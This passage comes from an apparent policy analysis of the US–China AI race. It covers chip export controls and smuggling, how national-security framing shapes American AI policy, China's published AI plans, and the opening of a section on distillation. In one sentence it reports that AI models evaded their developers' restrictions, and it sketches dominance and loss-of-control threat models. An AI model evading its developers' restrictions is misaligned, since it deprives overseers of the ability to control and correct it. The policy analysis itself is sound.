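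### The November 2026 rule

The day before Kress spoke, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its broadest tightening since 2024. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers chips that Chinese companies use without owning. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems such as those used by online shops. Unless the buyer is an American company, the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

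Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP, in one data centre or a linked group. That equals about 760 H200s, which would take about 19 months to complete a training run of the size estimated for Qwen3-Max. Companies can still rent small amounts of computing power to run experiments or serve customers, and several unconnected data centres might each stay under the limit.

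China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" in Xinhua's report of 17 November (2026). Its Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

### Stockpiles, rented chips and smuggling

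Chinese companies prepared for the controls by buying chips in advance, and each new rule came with enough warning for them to buy more. DeepSeek's founder had bought about 10,000 A100s for his hedge fund before the first rules. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of the weaker chips that were still legal.

Renting chips was easier still, because the older rules governed their shipment, and a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia over the internet if someone else owned them. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cover such access before BIS acted, according to AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chinese owners of data centres abroad, however, had needed licences since November 2023. BIS repeated this requirement in guidance of May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's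 *Enforcement pause has limits* summarises. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster think some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to dispute.

Estimates of the scale of chip smuggling are wide because it is illegal. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The case that has drawn the most attention concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. It reportedly agreed to buy $12 billion of Nvidia chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent on elsewhere.

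Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him within two weeks. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He had never before acknowledged that chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

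Huang acknowledged that chips are smuggled, but he gave no numbers, blamed distant resellers and insisted that Nvidia had followed the law. He also said that the company had found no proof against Megaspeed, but that Megaspeed had kept Nvidia's inspectors from looking at some of its boxes, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed, and the Justice Department is investigating. The testimony confirms that smuggling happens, which Nvidia had an interest in denying, but it doesn't show how much smuggling has helped Chinese developers.

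Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that training on American models' outputs may be another way around chip controls.

### Did the controls slow China or redirect it?

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a Chinese interview in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and had gone back to Nvidia's after repeated failures. If the report is right, the shortage delayed the company's work and raised its costs.

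The gap in compute is weaker evidence of the controls' effect than it looks, because American developers are far better funded and would own more chips even in a free market. The lag between American and Chinese models rose during 2025 but had fallen again by July 2026, so it has not grown steadily as the rules tightened. The controls may have kept China from catching up completely, but no one can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unrestricted chips. My assessment would be wrong if most of the chips they use are smuggled or rented, because the controls would then have restricted much less than they appear to.

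Critics argue that the controls also strengthened China's AI sector, which they were meant to weaken. Jin and colleagues tested part of this argument by counting "forks", the copies that programmers make of a public software project to change it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls on advanced chips. After 2022 Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that use less compute, such as compressing models and adjusting only a small part of their weights.

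That pattern fits the idea that scarcity pushed Chinese developers towards models they could run and improve themselves, but Jin and colleagues describe an association rather than a cause. China was promoting open-source software well before 2022, and its start-ups had a commercial reason to publish their weights, since free models win users quickly. The extra 0.131 forks per project each week also measures programmers' interest rather than companies' decisions to release flagship models.

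The case that the controls encouraged Chinese chip-making is stronger, though they did not start it. China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. In May 2024 it added a third phase worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had also told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Blocking H200s gives Chinese manufacturers customers they might otherwise lose, but leaves Chinese AI developers with less compute now.

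### Does the record fit a spiral?

China timed its mineral controls to follow American or allied measures. They came three days after such measures in July 2023, three days after in October 2023, one day after in December 2024 and ten days after in October 2025. Drafting such rules takes longer than that, so Chinese officials had probably prepared them in advance and waited for an occasion to issue them. In 2025 the ministry itself named the American measure.

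American moves are harder to trace to Chinese ones. BIS tightened its rules in 2023 because Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the old ones. The November 2026 rule followed a scandal about an American company. Unusually, BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to AP.

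The decisions to loosen chip controls fit Jervis's spiral model even less well. The Trump administration allowed chip sales in exchange for magnets and revenue, and it gave in to companies that wanted to sell. The clash over ownership rules and rare earths came closest to the model, but both sides suspended their measures within weeks.

The security dilemma helps explain why relaxing the controls did not restore the old trade. The United States had shown that it could cut off China's supply of chips, and then reversed its policy on the H20 twice in one year. A Chinese government that had concluded it could not rely on American chips had reason to block them even when the United States allowed their sale. American officials have drawn a similar lesson about Chinese rare earths.

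## How does national security framing shape American policy?

American officials and companies have invoked the race with China to argue for public spending, faster building permits, lighter regulation, and both tighter and looser chip controls. The framing makes almost any proposal easier to defend in Washington, but it doesn't determine which ones are adopted. Since June 2026, it has also helped justify closer government scrutiny of frontier models. The Trump administration had mostly tried to remove such scrutiny for more than a year before that.

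### The security case

Much of the national security case doesn't depend on assumptions about superintelligence. Armed forces that use frontier models to sift intelligence or write software may act faster than forces that don't. The advantage is easier to see in cyber operations. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos was highly proficient at finding flaws in existing software (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Anthropic and the government at first restricted access to Mythos, but experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar capabilities or would before long. Even a short lead is useful, because a country that gets such a model a few months early can use that time to repair its own systems and break into those of others.

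A more far-reaching fear is that the first country with vastly superior AI could dominate all the others for good. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine. It runs in steps:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research. Progress then depends on the quality of the best available AI, so the leader improves faster than its rivals and a small lead keeps growing.
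2. The leader uses its systems to design and operate new weapons. These might include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, swarms of autonomous drones, and missile defences good enough to cancel out nuclear deterrence.
3. The leader forces every other country to stop its own AI programme, by threat or by attack, and keeps its position permanently.

Some prominent people from American AI companies believe that even a temporary lead in AI could be very important. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that if AI progress accelerated sharply, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. If they are right, the recent American lead of four to nine months is very valuable, and a Chinese lead of the same length would be a disaster for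 the United States.

The doctrine assumes that the winner can control a system far more intelligent than its operators. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect whoever builds such a system to lose control of it. Other sceptics doubt that winning the race would bring military dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. They also cite others who expect espionage to wipe out any lead.

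AI systems already do a growing share of the research at companies such as Anthropic, which gives some support to the idea of a self-reinforcing lead, but there is no comparable evidence that a leader could disarm a nuclear power. Proponents can argue that even a small chance of permanent subordination justifies a large effort to avoid it. But that reasoning applies equally to the chance of losing control of the technology and to the chance that a rival who expects to lose will strike first.

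### Frontier models in the American military

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era directive and ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, build high-security computing facilities, and recruit a reserve of outside experts. It also required the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that agencies must help protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

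The fact sheet names no missions, so it shows that the military has access to frontier models but not how they have affected any operation. According to Klare, Anthropic insisted during a contract dispute in February 2026 that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. He declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which largely barred it from federal contracts. The dispute went to federal court, and in September many agencies were still using Claude in some capacity.

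The June memorandum favored the Pentagon's position. Under it, companies need prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, and the government may drop suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. Anthropic had itself urged the government to strengthen American dominance in AI. Once officials treated the company's product as essential to national security, they were less willing to let Anthropic decide how they used it.

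### What officials have used the race to justify

The most ambitious proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose mandate is to report to Congress on the national security implications of trade with China (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). In November 2024, the commission made 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, which the commission described as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

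The commission used the comparison to justify spending. It wanted multi-year contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies (Valverde, 2024, *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development*). It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority rating, DX, which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders before other customers' orders. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. He later became an under secretary of state.

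A year later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a different response to the same rivalry. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins by recommending a single agency that would combine the offices running export controls and sanctions, because China kept evading these restrictions.

Trump's administration applied the framing more broadly. In the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading military power, according to the law firm Katten. The plan contained more than 90 proposals, which pulled in several directions:

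- Fewer rules: agencies were to remove regulations that might slow AI development.
- Faster permits: agencies were to approve data centres and other AI infrastructure more quickly, as the law firm McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) explains.
- Export limits: the government was to tighten controls on adversaries while offering allies complete packages of American AI technology, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

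On the same day, Trump signed orders to change data-centre permits, promote AI exports and prevent "woke AI" in government. The last has no obvious connection to China, but the government's *AI Action Plan* website lists all three under a statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance.

Appeals to the race with China did not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the arms race to China. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Trump then pursued part of the same goal by executive order in December. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court and a condition that denies some federal funding to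 states whose AI laws are "onerous".

By autumn 2026 Trump was using stronger language about AI, but it was less clear what he meant in practice. In September he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and claimed that the United States was leading China. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

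Trump said his Super Intelligence Force would coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead. He announced it days after AI executives had, by his account, signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he did not state the group's powers or outline specific actions or oversight. At its launch, the national security framing justified little more than the creation of the group.

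### What companies ask for

Companies were using China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, instead used China as an example of too much regulation, cautioning senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place".

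The examples below, mainly from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, show that the US-China rivalry can be used to justify many different requests.

| Who | What they wanted | How they invoked China |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Defeat of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill requiring safety tests before powerful models were released | A website it funded warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
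| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training | Its 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times |
| Scale AI, a military contractor | More military spending on AI | Its chief executive told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Amodei warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily |
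| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | It argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world |

Each request fits the company's business. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, and chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Their arguments may still be right, but none of these companies is a neutral judge of the threat. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic used the same framing to ask the government both to remove regulatory barriers to rapid AI deployment and to develop the ability to test any powerful AI system quickly.

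Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was making such arguments as early as 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how technology companies and investors have used the race with China to promote policies they favor, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The Transformer article draws on the study and traces this history from 2017, using advertisements, policy submissions, hearings, and the jobs and funding that connect companies, think tanks and officials.

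It describes two networks with different ideas of what winning means. Under Biden, the influential figures included Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and people connected with the think tanks CSET and RAND. Many of them thought AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance, so they wanted to restrict China's access to chips. Under Trump, officials with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel gained influence. Several of them doubted AGI was close. For them, winning meant getting the world to use American technology, so they favoured exports and lighter regulation.

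That account explains why chip policy could reverse while the talk of a race continued. However, tracing officials' connections to the industry cannot show that those connections decided a policy, since an official may have held the same views before meeting anyone from it. The sources also have their own interests. Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and RAND and has close links with Anthropic, as Transformer discloses in the article.

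A more direct case of lobbying came in May 2026, when Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks called Trump about an order on frontier AI that he was due to sign on 21 May. They argued that its 90-day review window would slow American developers in the race with China, according to R&D World. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, then signed a near-identical order twelve days later. The calls evidently delayed the order, but it is less clear how much they changed it.

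In a June 2026 Brookings discussion, one speaker denied that the idea of an AI race with China motivates most American policy, arguing that people overemphasise it because it is simple. The Trump administration's chip deals support that view. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, argues that the idea matters because it wins American AI companies the support of their own government and perhaps of other governments.

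### Does dropping safety rules buy security?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* tests the case for lighter rules on its own terms. Its author, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI raises real security problems and asks whether deregulation solves them. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three assumptions, all of them false:

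- Deregulation produces a lasting lead. Abiri answers that AI capabilities spread too quickly, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
- Rules seriously slow innovation. He answers that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry.
- Extra speed makes a country safer overall. He answers that weaker oversight makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier now, could put biological weapons within reach of small groups later, and could end with countries deploying AGI that they cannot control.

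Abiri is right that leads have been short, but percentage gaps make them look shorter than they are. The best Chinese models have recently trailed by four to nine months. If AI is an ordinary technology, a lead of that length cannot justify giving up permanent safeguards. But believers in the dominance doctrine already accept that leads are short, and think every month matters because of it.

Abiri's argument about innovation has weaker support. As he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a car does not become outdated within months of its release, as an AI model can. AI companies say that regulation does burden them. OpenAI warned the White House that a patchwork of state rules risked "bogging down innovation", and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

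The 90-day review that Musk and the others opposed would be a serious handicap if it stopped all work on a model. Three months is between a third and three-quarters of the recent American lead. At the usual rate of progress, it equals about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index.

A review before release would slow developers much less than that. A developer could keep training its next model and using the new one internally, and a fixed wait would delay every release by the same three months without slowing the rate of progress. Customers would still wait longer, and a Chinese rival might reach them first. Rules that only require a company to publish a safety plan or report accidents should slow it even less. The effect of regulation therefore depends on the particular rule, a point often missing from general arguments for and against regulation.

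The delay would also matter less if Chinese developers faced delays of their own. Abiri notes that China dropped a proposed licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

### Where the framing led to more oversight

The order that Trump finally signed on 2 June 2026 used the same rivalry to support government testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It then directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can submit these models for government review before release, so that the government can find flaws and the company can fix them.

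The NSA will make that decision using a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers can ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to qualify. The order also creates a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems.

Klare attributes the change partly to AI models that had evaded their developers' restrictions, and partly to Mythos. If a Chinese developer might soon have a similar model, the United States needed to find the flaws in its own software first. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official whom Klare quotes, warned that China might be closer to building its own Mythos than many American policymakers hoped. Fear of China, which had earlier been a reason to release models without delay, now gave the government a reason to examine them first.

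The memorandum signed three days after the order requires testing and verification of AI systems across the military and intelligence agencies. It also bans using AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. These safeguards are real, but they leave the government to supervise itself, whereas Anthropic had wanted limits written into its contract.

Export controls are also a form of oversight, particularly when they cover model weights, as the abandoned diffusion rule would have done. All these measures focus on dangers a foreign adversary could exploit. They protect less against harms unrelated to China, and the June order's review of new models is voluntary.

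## Is China racing toward the same goal?

In its published plans, China prioritizes spreading AI through factories, services and government by 2030. Much American policy is instead based on the assumption that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Several Chinese companies do aim to build AGI, and the Chinese state acquired a stake in one of them in 2026.

### The argument that only one side is racing

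Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, accepts that China competes in AI but argues that the two countries are not in a race to superintelligence, because Beijing is not trying to build it first and use it to dominate everyone else. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he describes the idea that China is racing for lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

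Transformer makes the fullest case that China is pursuing wide use of AI more than AGI. China's government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, as it would need to for a state-led attempt to build AGI by the American method. Its top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a threshold to cross. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, adds that spreading AI suits a country with strong industry, plenty of industrial data and too few advanced chips.

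The people making this argument often work together. The Transformer article's author wrote a study of the race narrative with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who denied in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race was under way, are also Rendall's two co-authors. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the Chinese documents, which anyone can check.

### China's published plans

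The main document is the *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as AI Plus, from the State Council, China's cabinet. The council wants AI integrated into six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and "smart" devices, including phones, cars and home appliances, by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Someone who buys a phone with an AI assistant could count towards the target, so China could meet it without integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy, which is how *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the goal.

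AI Plus mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, but it covers more than consumer products. It also calls for very large computing clusters, new model designs, "strategic capital" and greater use of AI in "maintaining and shaping national security".

In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and seven other agencies published more detailed targets in *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027 they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models. They also want 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications. These targets are for using existing kinds of AI. The agencies also mention frontier research, including chips for training and laboratories for "world models", which simulate how an environment behaves, but they set no numbers or dates for it.

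The *15th Five-Year Plan*, which covers 2026 to 2030, comes closest to an official AGI goal. In one English translation, it promises "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese sentence, quoted in the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively". The phrase is less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. The plan also promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Its chapters on computing and on AI's uses set no date for AGI and no goal of reaching it first.

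Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the plan. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI, five times as many as in the previous plan, while Caixin Global (2026) finds the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasises a promise of "extraordinary measures". That promise appears in the plan's section on key technologies and applies to chips, basic software, machine tools, scientific instruments, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The plan covers AI in the next section, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. Chinese planners seem more worried about depending on foreign suppliers than about losing a race to AGI.

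Xi Jinping's public statements fit both readings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that at a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called AI a "strategic technology", told officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In November 2026, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was an engine of growth and urged its "broad application" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). He also presented China as a vast testing ground for robots, self-driving cars and delivery drones (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). The Politburo speech is better evidence of what Xi tells his own officials, since a leader is unlikely to announce a bid for supremacy at a trade summit.

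China also has domestic reasons to favour adoption. VandeHei points to a population that has shrunk for four years and to youth unemployment of 19 per cent. Robots can replace retiring workers whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. But he also thinks both governments expect the country with the most powerful AI to win economically and militarily. If so, China's government may want both the best models and the widest adoption.

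### What the companies want

Chinese developers are much more open about wanting AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has described the same goal. In early 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. That September, Wu named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

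Some Chinese developers now hope to use AI to build better AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to catch up on self-improving systems after Anthropic said its Mythos model was edging closer to self-improvement. By November, Z.AI wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu is at least one exception.

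Chinese and American researchers can use the term AGI for different projects. Transformer notes that several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. American developers mostly expect to reach it by training larger language models. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan says Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and use in physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because the government favours those aims.

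The sums Chinese companies are raising and committing are now large enough to take their stated ambition seriously, though American companies still spend far more. Transformer's argument that Chinese spending is too small to match that ambition is less convincing now. It cites Z.AI, which had raised about $2 billion, but Moonshot and DeepSeek each raised more than three times as much in 2026. Alibaba had also promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

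### What the state controls

Companies and the government can want different things. A developer wants the best chips, talented staff and customers, and it has to survive a domestic market that Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls brutal. Officials also want employment, censorship and independence from American suppliers. They have several ways to get them:

- **Approval:** companies must register their algorithms and pass security assessments before offering many AI services to the public. The five-year plan promises to strengthen both systems.
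- **Money:** a state fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, to invest in AI. The state-controlled Bank of China promised AI businesses 1 trillion yuan over five years, a total that includes loans. Local governments can also give companies vouchers for computing power.
- **Hardware:** officials decide which foreign chips may enter China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes that Chinese leaders have pushed developers towards domestic hardware but have not yet put the same pressure on their training methods.
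- **People:** authorities have advised leading AI researchers against travelling to the United States.
- **Law:** the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to help the state's intelligence work.

The Chinese government's limits on H200 imports are hard to reconcile with a sprint to superintelligence. If it expected the next year or two to decide the future, it would have wanted its developers to have those chips immediately. It might accept slower progress now to build up its own chip industry if it expects the contest to last decades.

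Because of these powers, company ambitions matter even if Beijing does not share them. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI would bring lasting dominance, they could direct money, chips and staff to an existing company rather than start a programme from nothing. The state's voting stake in DeepSeek already gives it a say in one such company, though not control of the research.

### Military and security use

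China's armed forces have a clear interest in AI. Janes reports that the country's five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which emphasises AI and autonomous systems. The evidence that the military uses commercial models ranges from purchasing records to allegations that outsiders cannot check.

Reuters published some of the most detailed evidence in October 2025, after examining hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen tenders that year in which military bodies referred to DeepSeek, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, had shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The tenders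 and research papers show what military units wanted to buy and what laboratories tried, but they don't show that troops rely on these systems.

Civilian officials use the models too. In February 2025 Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek to handle paperwork and public enquiries. AI Plus later set out to encourage this kind of use, although the same tools can help police and censors.

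The models are open-weight, so none of this requires the developer's help or shows that the developer works for the military. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool from Meta's Llama. Meta said that its terms prohibited such use.

American officials go further and claim that Chinese companies actively help China's military. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and that it appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. The official did not publish the records, and DeepSeek did not respond. A White House memo reported by the Financial Times that November accused Alibaba of helping Chinese military operations against American targets. Alibaba called the claims completely false, and the newspaper could not verify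 them.

State shareholders and the intelligence law are even weaker evidence, because they show that officials could demand a company's help but not that any company has given it. Chinese military use of AI is also weak evidence that the country is racing for superintelligence. The Pentagon has adopted frontier models too, and armed forces can want better planning software without expecting AI to surpass humans.

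### Did Chinese policy change in 2026?

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, though the Politburo had already called for attention to AGI in April 2023. China's legislature approved the plan in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the mention of AGI cannot have been a response to that model.

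Since then, the clearer change has been in how officials talk about AI's dangers. In September China's state security chief, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten the country's political system, according to VandeHei. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals contrary to human expectations and might threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The article did not call for slower development, and it may reflect the journal's own view more than a change of policy.

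A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously could become more willing to cooperate, or more afraid of the United States reaching one first. Xi was still promoting broad application of AI a few days after the *Qiushi* article appeared. Over the year, Chinese companies moved closer to the American goal and officials paid more attention to it, but the government announced no decision to make it a national goal.

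### How a false belief could come true

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Jervis's spiral would then begin with American officials mistakenly believing that China was racing and funding a programme to beat it. Chinese officials would respond by starting to race, and the Americans would take this as proof that they had been right.

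The belief can also weaken people who might have prevented the race. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told her group that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards, according to Transformer.

AI Impacts, a research group, points out that many people may be building AI as fast as they can when speed isn't their best strategy, even on purely selfish grounds. If they are mistaken about this, showing them the mistake could slow them down, but persuasion alone will not be enough if the incentives do reward speed.

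The opposite error is dangerous too. A government that wrongly assumed its rival was not racing could discover the truth too late to respond, and published plans would not reveal a secret programme. Some signs are harder to fake:

| Sign | If China is mainly spreading AI | If China is racing to superintelligence | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Many companies and users share it | The state concentrates it in one or two projects | A shared national network, and studies of very large clusters |
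| Foreign chips | Officials limit imports to help domestic makers | Developers may take every chip they can get | Tight limits on H200 imports |
| Openness | Companies publish their best models | The best models and methods become secret | Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, but some researchers face travel limits |
| State money | Most goes to factories, services and adoption | Much more goes to frontier training | Broad subsidies and a stake in DeepSeek |

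A single change could be misleading, because officials might allow more chip imports as part of a trade deal, or a company might stop publishing its models to charge for them. Several changes within a few months would be much harder to explain in these ways, particularly if the state also began moving chips and top researchers from rival companies into one project.

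## How does training on another model's output work?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can gain skills for far less than the teacher's owner spent developing them, particularly in mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check. Distillation transfers factual knowledge less well, and it still requires a strong base model and enough compute. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute between American and Chinese developers is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

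### Matching the teacher's probabilities

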